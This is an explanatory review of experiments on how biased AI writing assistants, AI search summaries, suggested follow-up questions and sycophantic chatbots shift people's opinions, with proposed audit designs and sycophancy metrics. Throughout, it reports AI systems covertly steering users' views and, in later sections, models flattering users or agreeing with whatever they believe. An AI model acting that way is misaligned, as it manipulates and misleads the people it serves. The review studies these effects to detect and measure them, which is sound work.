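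The second experiment offers a better comparison, because researchers can match each participant who didn't accept suggestions with people in the control group who started from the same opinion. But people who decline suggestions may be harder or easier to influence in general. A firmer test would show everyone the suggestions and disable the tab key for a randomly chosen half. If that half's opinions still shifted relative to a control group's, accepting text with a keystroke could not be the reason. Some of them might retype a suggestion, but researchers could detect this in the keystroke logs.

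### What suggestions do to a train of thought

There are independent reasons to think a rejected suggestion can still have an effect. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people right after they wrote about social media with one of the slanted assistants. The interviewer replayed each person's session, paused where a suggestion had appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking.

Many of the writers were still forming an idea when a suggestion appeared. Suggestions came after a pause of a second or two, which is when people stop to think, and writers found it hard not to read a sentence once it was on the screen. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one trained writer, who started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. Another explained that judging a suggested sentence took less effort than coming up with one.

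Most participants judged a suggested sentence by whether they agreed with it, or at least did not disagree. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Most people could say the same of many arguments on both sides of a question, so the assistant could influence what they wrote by repeatedly suggesting plausible arguments for one side, even if they never accepted a claim they thought false.

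Writers then shortened the suggested text, changed its wording and added examples from their lives, but usually kept the underlying point. Some who rejected a suggestion wrote a rebuttal of it, so the suggestion still determined their subject. Two writers said that after a few good suggestions, they began pressing tab to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", because the writer responds to ideas instead of starting with their own. Interviews with 19 people can't show how common it is, and people don't always know why they wrote something, even with a replay. The researchers therefore looked for signs of reactive writing in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

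Writing times fit this account. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared to the control group and estimated that ordinary pauses accounted for 72 of those seconds. Writers presumably spent the other 40 or so reading and judging the suggestions.

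The researchers also sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. The topic of addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions, 14.5% of the text its users submitted, and 7.5% of the text they typed themselves. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it and 1.65 times the odds of typing something about it in their own words.

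These odds are hard to interpret because writers also influence the suggestions. A language model continues the text it receives, so someone who has started writing about bullying will probably get suggestions about bullying. Part of the correlation between the suggestions and the writing would therefore exist even if people ignored every suggestion. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal.

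Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connections around the world. Both groups also covered a narrower range of subjects than people writing alone. This is good evidence that the assistants changed what people wrote about, though the totals include suggested text that people accepted. Comparing only the words people typed themselves would better test whether the suggestions redirected their thinking.

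### Why would this change an opinion?

A writer can cover a topic that the assistant chose without changing their view. Researchers have mostly used older ideas from psychology to explain the change in attitudes. The table shows what each idea predicts.

| Explanation | How the opinion changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The writer meets arguments they had not considered. | A list of the same arguments should work about as well. |
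| Cognitive dissonance | The writer has argued against their own view, finds this uncomfortable and adjusts the view to fit. | People who wrote against their own view should shift, especially if they felt free not to write it. |
| Self-perception | The writer works out what they think from what they have written. | People without a firm opinion should shift most, and learning that the assistant was slanted should weaken the shift. |
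| Biased scanning | The writer has spent several minutes thinking of one side's arguments, so those come to mind first. | The shift should depend on what the writer thought about, even if they accepted no text. |

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the last three were possibilities, but that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them. The first experiment does give some evidence against new information as the sole explanation. If people had changed their minds simply because they learned something, reading the arguments in a static list should have been about as effective as seeing them while writing, but it was less effective.

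It is less certain how much more the comparison with the list rules out, and the researchers' account of it changed. In the preprint's abstract, they concluded that the assistant worked partly by leading people to put biased views into their own writing. In the published abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they say only that easier access to biased information does not fully explain the effect. The later wording is better because the list and the assistant differed in several ways. People saw the list once, before they began writing, and could skim it, whereas the assistant's suggestions appeared at every pause and continued the sentence the writer was working on. An argument may simply be more persuasive when it appears at the right moment and fits what the person has just written. To test this,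 researchers could show the same suggestions at the same moments in a side panel, with no way to insert them.

Jakesch and colleagues gave another reason to doubt that the assistant influenced writers only by giving them information. Writers leaned towards the assistant's side from their first sentence, whereas the effect of learning from a series of arguments should build up gradually. This is weaker evidence than the list, since the first suggestion could have supplied the first sentence.

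Psychologists have long used cognitive dissonance to explain why people's attitudes change after writing. In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose. They tell some people that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others to write. According to the theory, people who felt free to refuse have no outside excuse for what they wrote, so they should feel more discomfort and change their attitudes more.

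In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who write against their own view change their attitudes more when they have a choice about writing it. They ran the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. The study they based theirs on had found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40) with ten people in each group. In the replication, people who had a choice did not change significantly more than people who had little choice. But people who wrote against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay.

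Both results matter for writing assistants. The second supports the idea that composing an argument can change the writer's attitude, whoever proposed the argument. The first counts against dissonance as the reason. *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?*, a critique of the replication, objects that the replication does not mention a pilot test. The instructions may therefore have failed to make people feel free, in which case the study did not properly test dissonance. This objection weakens the second result less, because that result did not depend on how free people felt.

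Cognitive dissonance also explains the writing studies poorly. In that account, writers change their opinion to relieve the discomfort of having written something that conflicts with it. But Bhat and colleagues' interviewees mostly accepted sentences they agreed with and felt in full control of their essays, so they would have had little discomfort to relieve.

Self-perception theory fits better, because most people in the 2023 study probably had no firm view on whether social media is good for society, and writers who feel in control will treat the finished text as their own opinion. The theory also implies that people should discount the text once they learn that the assistant was slanted, just as they would discount a statement that someone had pressured them to make. But in the second experiment of 2026, telling people about the slant did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

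Biased scanning probably fits the results best. It doesn't require writers to feel discomfort or to be unaware of the slant, because a person who knows the assistant was biased has still spent five minutes thinking about one side. It could also affect people who accepted no suggestions, as long as the suggestions steered their thoughts. It is compatible with the static list result too, if searching for words and examples to support an argument helps people remember it better than reading it does.

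The explanations also differ on how long the shift should last. People who have reached a new conclusion about what they believe might keep it, but if some arguments just come to mind more easily, that effect should fade within days. Neither study measured attitudes later, so this difference remains untested.

People might also go along with an assistant for social reasons, because they see it as an authority or feel they should cooperate with it. Jakesch and colleagues found that 84% of the people whose views matched the assistant's called it knowledgeable. Even among those whose views it contradicted, only 15% said it lacked expertise. But participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it, so the researchers thought social influence was limited.

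### What the writers noticed

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. In the 2023 study, only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's said the suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable". Among those with opposing views, 30% said this, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. In the 2026 study, about three-quarters called them balanced and reasonable, according to Science News.

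These figures probably overstate how unaware people were of the assistant's bias. Someone who thinks social media is harmful may find a string of criticisms "reasonable" without thinking it "balanced". The gap between 10% and 30% is also uncertain, because it relies on people's memories of their earlier opinions. People the assistant had persuaded, who were presumably the least suspicious of it, could have been wrongly counted as having agreed with it from the start.

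Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them. In 2023, 34% of those who shared its view said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who didn't share it. Dolan reports that in 2026 most people rejected the idea completely. The average shift in opinion doesn't show that most of these denials were wrong. If a quarter of the participants moved by two points and nobody else moved, the average shift would be half a point, and three-quarters of the participants would be correct to deny any influence.

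Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoid this difficulty in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by recording individual choices. They had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. The specialists were discussing technical decisions with the agent, not using autocomplete, and some may have gone along with it without being persuaded. But the study is direct evidence that people can follow a system's randomly chosen recommendation and then present its reasons as their own.

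### Why did the warnings fail?

In the second experiment of 2026, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, though pointing out the slant should help if people are influenced because they miss it. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci was surprised, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

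Warnings also worked in the search experiments, where a banner naming the favoured candidate cut vote manipulation power from 39.0% to 22.1%. No study has compared the two kinds of warning directly, but the difference has several likely explanations.

The search banner stayed on the screen with the results, but the writers saw their warning either before they started or after they had finished. By the third paragraph of an essay, a writer may no longer be thinking about where a suggested sentence came from when judging whether it sounds true. Williams-Ceci suspects that timing matters, and has suggested testing warnings that appear alongside the suggestions.

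People using the search engine could also counteract the bias by opening pages from the other side, which were further down the list. Marks beside each result led them to open more of these pages. The writing assistant offered nothing from the other side, so if a warned writer refused a suggestion and asked for another, the next one would lean the same way. To correct for the slant, writers would have had to think of the opposing arguments themselves while suggestions kept interrupting them.

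How specific a warning is may also matter. Being told "This assistant is biased" gives a writer little help in judging a suggested sentence that seems true and reasonable. The bias was in which true-sounding sentences the assistant suggested, and nobody can detect that by checking them one at a time.

Some of the search banner's apparent success may have been a demand effect. The warned writers also had a hint about the purpose of their study, but their attitudes still shifted, so the shift is harder to dismiss as an attempt to give the expected answer.

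The warnings may have helped a little without the experiment detecting it. If the 1,097 participants were spread evenly over the four groups (no assistant, an assistant without a warning, an assistant with a warning beforehand, and an assistant with an explanation afterwards), each group had about 274 people. If the unwarned shift was a *d* of 0.35 and a warning reduced it by 43%, as the banner did in the search experiment, the warned and unwarned groups would differ by 0.15. A simple comparison of groups this size would miss that difference more than half the time, although adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make it easier to detect. The result is still good evidence that a warning does not remove the influence of a slanted assistant.

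## How does a generated continuation differ from a ranked list of suggestions?

Warnings may have worked on search results and failed with writing assistants partly because the two systems present text differently. Following one slanted claim through three interfaces shows the differences.

### One claim in three interfaces

The assistant in the 2026 writing experiment suggested that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The US Supreme Court has upheld the death penalty for decades, so a system that keeps offering this argument without mentioning the court is slanted. (The wording in the examples below is invented.)

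Someone who types "death penalty" into a search engine might see the suggestions "death penalty states", "death penalty methods" and "death penalty cruel and unusual punishment". The last is a topic to search for, not a statement that the death penalty is cruel and unusual. A user who clicks it gets a page of results, which probably includes court rulings on the question.

If someone asks a chatbot "Is the death penalty constitutional?", it might answer that many legal scholars consider it cruel and unusual punishment. The user gets a conclusion and may never open a source or think to ask for the other side.

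If a writer begins an essay with "In my view, the death penalty", a writing assistant might suggest "is cruel and unusual punishment and should be illegal". It shows no alternatives, and if the writer presses tab, the claim becomes part of what they tell readers.

| Feature | Ranked list | Generated continuation | What changes in the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options on screen | Several | Usually one | Rank loses its meaning |
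| What the user gets | A query that leads to sources | A finished claim | There is no results page, so any effect is direct |
| What the user does with it | Asks a question | Signs a sentence | The user's text is no longer a clean record of their opinion |
| Who sees it | Many users | One writer | Researchers can't fix the text in advance |
| Same input again | Much the same list | Often different text | People in the same group see different things |

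The chatbot falls in between. It gives one finished claim, written for one conversation, but the user doesn't sign it.

### One answer instead of a list

Slant should be harder to notice in a single answer than in a list, where people can compare the items and a slanted one may stand out. Epstein and colleagues tested single answers in three experiments with 1,736 Americans, and they call the resulting change in opinions the answer bot effect.

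In the first experiment, 421 people researched the Australian candidates Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott using slanted search results. About half also saw a box above the results that called the candidate they favoured "the better candidate". The box imitated Google's featured snippets, which are extracts from web pages. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) explains that Google highlighted these extracts above its results before it introduced AI summaries. The box added little to the vote manipulation power (VMP), which was 48.7% with it and 44.1% without it, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. People who saw the box clicked on fewer results, an average of 3.35 compared with 4.25.

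In the second experiment, with 177 people, the results alternated between the candidates, so only the box was slanted. VMP was 38.6%, almost as high as with a whole page of slanted results, but the box moved people less than half as far on an 11-point scale of voting preference. They moved 0.89 points, compared with 1.96 points in the first experiment's group that saw slanted results and no box.

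The subgroup figures imply that votes for the favoured candidate rose from 44 to 61 among the 119 people who saw a box. The VMP of 38.6% is therefore a net gain of 17 votes relative to the original 44, or about 14 votes for every 100 people. The reported significance test (*z* = 5.50) matches a calculation that wrongly treats 38.6% as the share of the 119 who changed their votes. The change on the scale was also statistically significant and is better evidence.

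Some of that change may be a demand effect, since participants had read a recommendation and then had to say whom they would vote for. The box gave almost no information about the candidates except which one was better, and participants' ratings of the two did not shift significantly in favour of the recommended candidate.

The third experiment removed the search results. Its 1,138 participants asked an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the candidates in Australia's 2019 election. They chose one, four or six questions from a list of ten, on subjects such as terrorism and student debt, and heard a scripted answer to each. The scripts for the two slanted groups were nearly identical apart from the candidates' names. This kept one candidate from having better material than the other, which could happen with real web pages.

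For some participants, the second answer favoured the rival, to disguise the slant. The table covers only people who heard slanted answers. The vote counts are reconstructed from the published percentages and significance tests.

| Answers for / against the favoured candidate | People | Votes, before → after | VMP (%) | Net gain per 100 people | Shift on the 11-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
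| 1 / 0 | 142 | 73 → 105 | 43.8 | 22.5 | 1.09 |
| 3 / 1 | 156 | 71 → 113 | 59.2 | 26.9 | 1.48 |
| 4 / 0 | 153 | 79 → 126 | 59.5 | 30.7 | 2.42 |
| 5 / 1 | 154 | 90 → 135 | 50.0 | 29.2 | 2.06 |
| 6 / 0 | 145 | 76 → 126 | 65.8 | 34.5 | 2.46 |

A single spoken answer lasting a few seconds shifted preferences by more than a point. Four answers shifted them more than twice as much, and six answers had hardly any more effect than four.

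VMP misses part of this pattern. In the four-question groups, it was nearly the same with the opposing answer (59.2%) as without it (59.5%), although that answer cut the shift on the scale by more than a third. VMP was also lower in the 5/1 group than in the 3/1 group, even though the 5/1 group moved further on the scale and gained more votes per 100 people. This is because 58% of the 5/1 group already supported the favoured candidate, compared with 46% of the 3/1 group.

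The experiment supports the idea that the slant of a single answer is hard to notice. Only 5% of people reported bias after one answer, against 24% after four and 41% after six with no opposing answer. After four answers, people who noticed the bias had a much lower VMP than those who didn't (21.7%, against 75.0%). VMP was also lower among people who noticed the bias in a slanted box above balanced search results (12.5%, against 44.4%). But when the search results themselves were slanted, people who noticed shifted more than those who didn't. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people have learned to trust the order of search results more than a lone answer. They may be right, but noticing made almost no difference among people who heard six answers. People also weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, so something else about them may explain the differences.

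A single answer also changes what researchers can vary. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* gave each search result a stance score from −3 to +3 and controlled which score appeared at each rank. One slanted page began with −3, −2 and −1, and its mirror image began with +3, +2 and +1. A single continuation has no ranks. An argument that a search engine places fourth is still on the screen, but one that a language model scores second highest may never appear. The closest equivalent to rank is the share of continuations that favour each side across all the pauses in a writing session.

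### Sources or a finished claim

A suggested query influences opinion mainly through the pages it leads to, which may contradict one another or the query. A generated continuation can state a complete claim without sending the reader to pages that might contradict it, so its effect should be more predictable.

An AI summary above search results puts a generated claim on the same page as a ranked list of sources. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four favourable, four unfavourable and four neutral results, in random order. Most also had a 100-word GPT-4o summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

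The summaries contained only information from the results above or below them, yet they moved attitudes towards their side by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale (a *d* of about 0.25 in each direction). Summaries of harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. Summaries of harms moved attitudes slightly further at the top of the page than in the middle (*d* = 0.17), but for summaries of benefits the difference was too small to be sure of.

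People may have been responding to an unbalanced page rather than to a finished claim, because the summary repeated one side's points. A control group that saw the same points repeated as extra search results would show whether the summary format has its own effect. Participants also couldn't click on the results, but Epstein and colleagues' second experiment suggests that clicking wouldn't remove the effect. People in that experiment could open balanced pages, and the box still moved their preferences.

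A summary can also differ from its sources without the reader knowing. Researchers at UC San Diego found that language models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original reviews in 26.5% of cases. A study of finished claims must therefore record what each one left out, just as a study of queries must record the results. It could also test beliefs in the strict sense, for example by asking whether the Supreme Court has ruled the death penalty unconstitutional.

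### A question asked or a sentence signed

A search query doesn't commit the user to a view. People might look up "death penalty cruel and unusual punishment" because they agree with the argument, want to rebut it or have never heard of it. But readers take a sentence in an essay as the writer's opinion. If people infer their own opinions from what they have written, including a claim in their own essay should change their minds more than reading it does.

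The evidence for this is thin. The writing assistant's advantage over a static list of arguments fits this idea, but it could also have come from better timing. A cleaner test would give everyone the same text at the same moment and randomly assign them to put it either in a post under their own name or in a private note about what other people think.

Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* describes a study in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested 440 prompt variations on leading models. Rephrasing a user's statement as a question reduced the models' tendency to agree by 24%. Someone using a chatbot can choose to ask a question, but an inline assistant mostly receives unfinished statements, so it may be more likely to follow the writer's opinion.

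### When the text depends on the participant

Many people see the same search suggestion, so they can report it and the company can remove it for everyone. A generated continuation may appear in only one document, where only the writer can report it. It may also be more persuasive because it fits the writer's own sentence.

That fit is a problem for experimenters. What a participant sees depends on three things:

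text shown = *f*(hidden instruction, what the participant has typed, chance)

Researchers control only the instruction given to the model. If they assign it at random, they can validly estimate its effect by comparing everyone whose assistant was told to favour the death penalty with everyone whose assistant was told to oppose it. This comparison doesn't give the effect of any particular sentence, because people with different views type different things and see different sentences. The instruction may also slant the model's suggestions least for the people who disagree with it most, because their own text shifts its suggestions in the opposite direction.

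Conversation probably adds to this dependence. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) compared a conventional search engine with chatbots in an experiment with 115 people who researched controversial topics. People put more of their existing views into their questions to a chatbot, as the researchers had expected, partly because earlier work had found conversational queries to be wordier and more subjective. A chatbot may also respond to who the user seems to be. To test this, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models the same questions as a "progressive Democrat" and as a "conservative Republican".

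Researchers can regain some control in several ways, each with a drawback. Xu and colleagues wrote all their summaries in advance, which makes the experiment easy to repeat but means the summaries aren't tailored to what each participant writes. Epstein and colleagues let people choose their questions but scripted every answer. *DeliberationBench* (2026) pre-filled the chat box with a message asking the chatbot to help participants explore their views on a topic, which they could edit before sending. This makes the openings more alike, although the conversations can diverge after that. The control group chatted about travel, so the comparison also accounts for any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

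Researchers could also randomise the continuations themselves. Each time the writer paused, the model would write one continuation for each side, and a coin toss would decide which to show. The toss doesn't depend on what the writer has typed, so if writers go on to argue differently after the two kinds of continuation, the continuations are the cause. This would solve the main problem in Bhat and colleagues' analysis of writing sessions, where writers and suggestions influenced each other. With a fair coin, everyone would see both sides about equally often, so researchers would learn little from the final attitude survey. To measure attitudes, they could weight the coin so that some writers saw one side at 80% of their pauses and others saw it at 20%.

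Variation between continuations makes an experiment harder to repeat, especially once a company retires the model, so researchers need to save every text that participants saw. But the results of an experiment with thousands of different continuations depend less on any one of them. Xu and colleagues used one summary for each side of each topic, so an unusually persuasive one could have distorted the results. Autocomplete isn't perfectly stable either. *Searching for Representation* (2021) cites earlier research that found a high turnover in Google's suggestions.

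### Suggested follow-up questions

Follow-up questions that a chatbot or search engine suggests after an answer are probably the current feature most similar to autocomplete. Like search suggestions, they usually appear in a short list and lead to another answer, but a language model can write them specifically for one conversation.

An older version is "People Also Ask", a box of questions on search results pages. Clicking a question reveals its answer and can bring up more questions. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) explains that the box suggests the next step in an inquiry instead of helping with the current one.

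Google has since built follow-ups into its AI summaries, called AI Overviews. In May 2026 Google said that users worldwide could go straight from an AI Overview to a conversation in AI Mode, which by then had more than a billion monthly users. Sometimes Google also writes the follow-up question, and Schwartz (2026, *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel*) described a row of ready-made queries inside an AI Overview, though he said it was rare. AI Mode has offered follow-up questions for much longer, and in November Google was testing a multiple-choice version (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*). Google also has a commercial interest in what people ask next, because it now shows ads in answers to follow-up queries (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*).

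Two Chinese companies have published details of how they train such systems. *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the one in Cici, a chatbot from ByteDance. After each answer, a language model suggests three questions. The researchers trained it partly on 950,000 pairs of suggestions in which a user had clicked one and ignored the other. Users tended to click whatever came first, so the researchers kept only cases where someone had skipped the first suggestion. In a week-long test on live users, the best version raised the click rate by 34% compared with a model guided only by written instructions.

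*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Baidu that suggests questions and also uses the user's profile, including age and interests. Training the model only to get clicks raised the click rate by 60% but made the suggested questions more alike, lowering their diversity score from 86 to 66. Rewarding diversity as well restored the score and raised clicks further.

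Neither system's training included a check for political balance. Cici's diversity reward compares the words in the three questions. It would therefore give a high score to "Why are innocent people on death row?", "How much do executions cost?" and "Which countries have abolished capital punishment?", although all three point towards arguments against the death penalty. Training on clicks could also introduce an unintended slant. In the search suggestion experiments, negative suggestions attracted far more than their share of clicks, and a model that learned this would write more of them.

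No published study seems to have audited these questions for slant or measured their effect on opinions. Existing research mostly measures clicks and usefulness. In *ConSearcher* (2026), a study of a conversational search tool, 16 participants said that personalised features, including the suggested queries, helped them express their circumstances. One took up a suggestion and asked whether it would be hard to apply for a PhD without having worked as a laboratory assistant, a worry she might not have had before.

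A follow-up question could change opinions through what it assumes or through the answer it leads to. For example, "Why are innocent people on death row?" assumes that there are some. The Alexa experiment comes closest to testing these effects, since people clicked on questions and heard answers, but everyone chose from the same ten questions and only the answers were slanted.

The experiment proposed for search suggestions would also work for suggested follow-up questions. Everyone would see the same saved answer about the death penalty, followed by a randomly assigned set of three questions that leans for it, leans against it or is mixed. They would then read the same balanced overview whatever they clicked, so any difference in opinion between the groups would be a direct effect of the questions. Because the first answer is the same for everyone, the researchers could write the questions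 in advance, which they can't do for a writing assistant.

Auditors could start from one neutral exchange and follow each suggested question to the next set, as they do with autocomplete. For a system like Baidu's, they would also need to vary the user's age and interests, because a test with a blank profile could miss a slant that only some users see.

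## Can these designs detect a model that agrees with whatever the user believes?

Most experiments on search rankings and writing assistants test for a fixed slant. Researchers choose a side, set the system to favour it and check whether average opinion moves that way. A sycophantic model favours whichever side each user already holds, so it can change everyone's opinion without moving the average. The same experiments can detect this effect if researchers record which side each person starts on and analyse the two sides separately.

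### How the average hides sycophancy

Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the death penalty discuss it with a sycophantic model and rate their support from 1 to 5 before and after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Opponents | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Average of everyone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap between the sides | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Both sides have moved, but the average is still 3.0, so a comparison of averages would find no effect.

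If the sides were unequal, with 160 supporters and 40 opponents, the average would rise by 0.18 points (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3), and researchers might wrongly conclude that the model has a fixed slant in favour of the death penalty.

Effects in real data can cancel out in the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,510 Americans which way they were leaning on decisions such as how much money to give a stranger, then had them discuss some of the decisions with a chatbot. Compared with deciding alone, chatting lowered the choices of people who leaned towards a higher figure by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people who leaned towards a lower one by 0.103. If the two groups were the same size, the average fell by only 0.005 standard deviations. The two sides moved closer together, though most people would expect a sycophantic chatbot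 to push them further apart. A comparison of averages would have missed either change.

### Keeping track of each person's side

To catch movement in both directions, researchers can give each person a sign, +1 if their first answer is above the middle of the scale and −1 if it is below. They then multiply each person's change by that sign:

signed shift = mean of (after − before) × sign in the treated group, minus the same mean in the control group

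In the example, supporters contribute 0.3 × 1 and opponents −0.3 × −1, so the treated group's mean is 0.3. A positive signed shift means the model moved people further towards the side they started on, and a negative one means it moved them back. A model with a fixed slant that raised everyone's rating by 0.3 would score +0.3 for supporters and −0.3 for opponents, which cancel to zero. Researchers can therefore use the same data to look for a fixed slant with the ordinary average and for sycophancy with the signed shift. If one side is larger, they should average the two sides' means, because otherwise a fixed slant will also show up in the signed shift.

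The control group is essential because extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle even without treatment. Someone who picks 5 may have felt unusually sure that day or misread the scale, and can only give the same answer or a lower one next time. Suppose supporters in the control group drift from 4.0 to 3.9 and opponents from 2.0 to 2.1. The control group's mean is then −0.1, and the signed shift is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. Without a control group, a model that pushed people outwards by 0.1 would seem to have no effect, because the drift would cancel it out.

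Answers can also drift for other reasons. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over several sessions, people in every group came to see the chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it. In a personalised group alone, these changes would have looked like effects of personalisation.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured how much the chat changed the gap between people who had leaned up and people who had leaned down. When the two sides are equal in size, this change is twice the signed shift (0.6 and 0.3 in the example, before allowing for drift). Some researchers instead measure how extreme people's attitudes are. If extremeness means distance from the middle of the scale, this measure misses people who switch sides, since someone who goes from 4 to 2 is as extreme as before.

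### Testing the model's replies

Auditors can also test for sycophancy without measuring anyone's opinions. They pose as two users with opposite views, ask the model the same question many times as each user, and count how often it supports one claim in each case. The sycophancy score is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. A model that ignores the user's view scores 0, even if it has a strong slant, and one that always agrees with the user scores 100.

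*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with 20 attempts for each stance, and gives the percentage of replies that agreed with the user. The last column below converts these percentages into the score, assuming that a reply disagreeing with one side supports the other.

| Topic | Agreed with users on side A (%) | Agreed with users on side B (%) | Score (A + B − 100) |
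|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| City or country | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Sugar | 90 | 74 | 64 |
| Remote work | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Books or films | 90 | 16 | 6 |
| Evolution | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Vegetarianism | 85 | 0 | −15 |

The model agreed with both cat lovers and dog lovers, but it favoured the same side on remote work and vegetarianism whatever the user believed. With 20 replies per stance, a score of 80 could be off by nearly 20 points, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

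An auditor who tested only side A would have rated the model as equally sycophantic on remote work and on cats and dogs, because it agreed every time on both topics. Simpler benchmarks share this weakness. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a widely used one that counts any reply matching the user's stated opinion as sycophantic. Unless the users' opinions are balanced, a model with a fixed slant can get a high sycophancy score just because it was tested on people who share that slant.

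For factual questions, auditors can check whether a model makes more errors when the user states a wrong belief. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested each question with and without a line such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. Questions that the model got wrong both times cancelled out, so the difference in errors measured only those caused by the user's belief.

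Scores for commercial models vary with the test:

- Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
- A benchmark called ELEPHANT gives models both sides of a moral conflict. *When the market asks no price* reports that models told both sides they were right in 48% of cases.
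- Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages, two opposite leanings for each of 30 decisions, to 54 models from eight companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbots in their experiment, and newer models were not clearly worse than older ones.

The ordinary chatbots in that experiment, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were clearly sycophantic, though less than the headline figure suggests. The researchers say the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Their regression implies that the chatbot raised a given argument about 40% of the time for users whose leaning the argument supported and 26% of the time for users whose leaning it opposed, a difference of 14 points. The 29-point figure adds two such differences, one for each direction of leaning.

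A model's rank can also depend on the benchmark. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. SycEval tests whether a model abandons its answer when a user objects, while ELEPHANT tests whether it protects the user's self-image. Even a single benchmark can mix several behaviours. According to *PARROT* (2025), the four tests in Syco-bench, which include picking sides and mirroring, correlate at less than 0.3. A model's score on one of them is therefore a poor predictor of its scores on the others, and researchers who study opinions need a test that uses opinions.

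### What happens to people who talk with a sycophantic chatbot

In an experiment about personal quarrels, researchers can use the ordinary average because nearly everyone starts on their own side. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked with the endorsing model afterwards rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

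In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a single reply. The differences in how right they felt were larger, 2.04 and 1.53 points. These experiments are closer to testing a fixed slant, because the researchers assigned the verdict and the participants weren't defending anything they had done themselves.

None of the three experiments had a neutral group, and the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore show the gap between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval, but not how far either response moved people from where they would have been without AI. Disapproval could account for much of the gap.

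Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) did include a control group in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it, talked with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. Depending on the group, the chatbot affirmed their view, questioned it, had no special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

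The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less so. Chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the study. In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some chatbots gave facts for or against the person's view and others only validated or disagreed. The change in attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, while how much people enjoyed the conversation depended mainly on validation.

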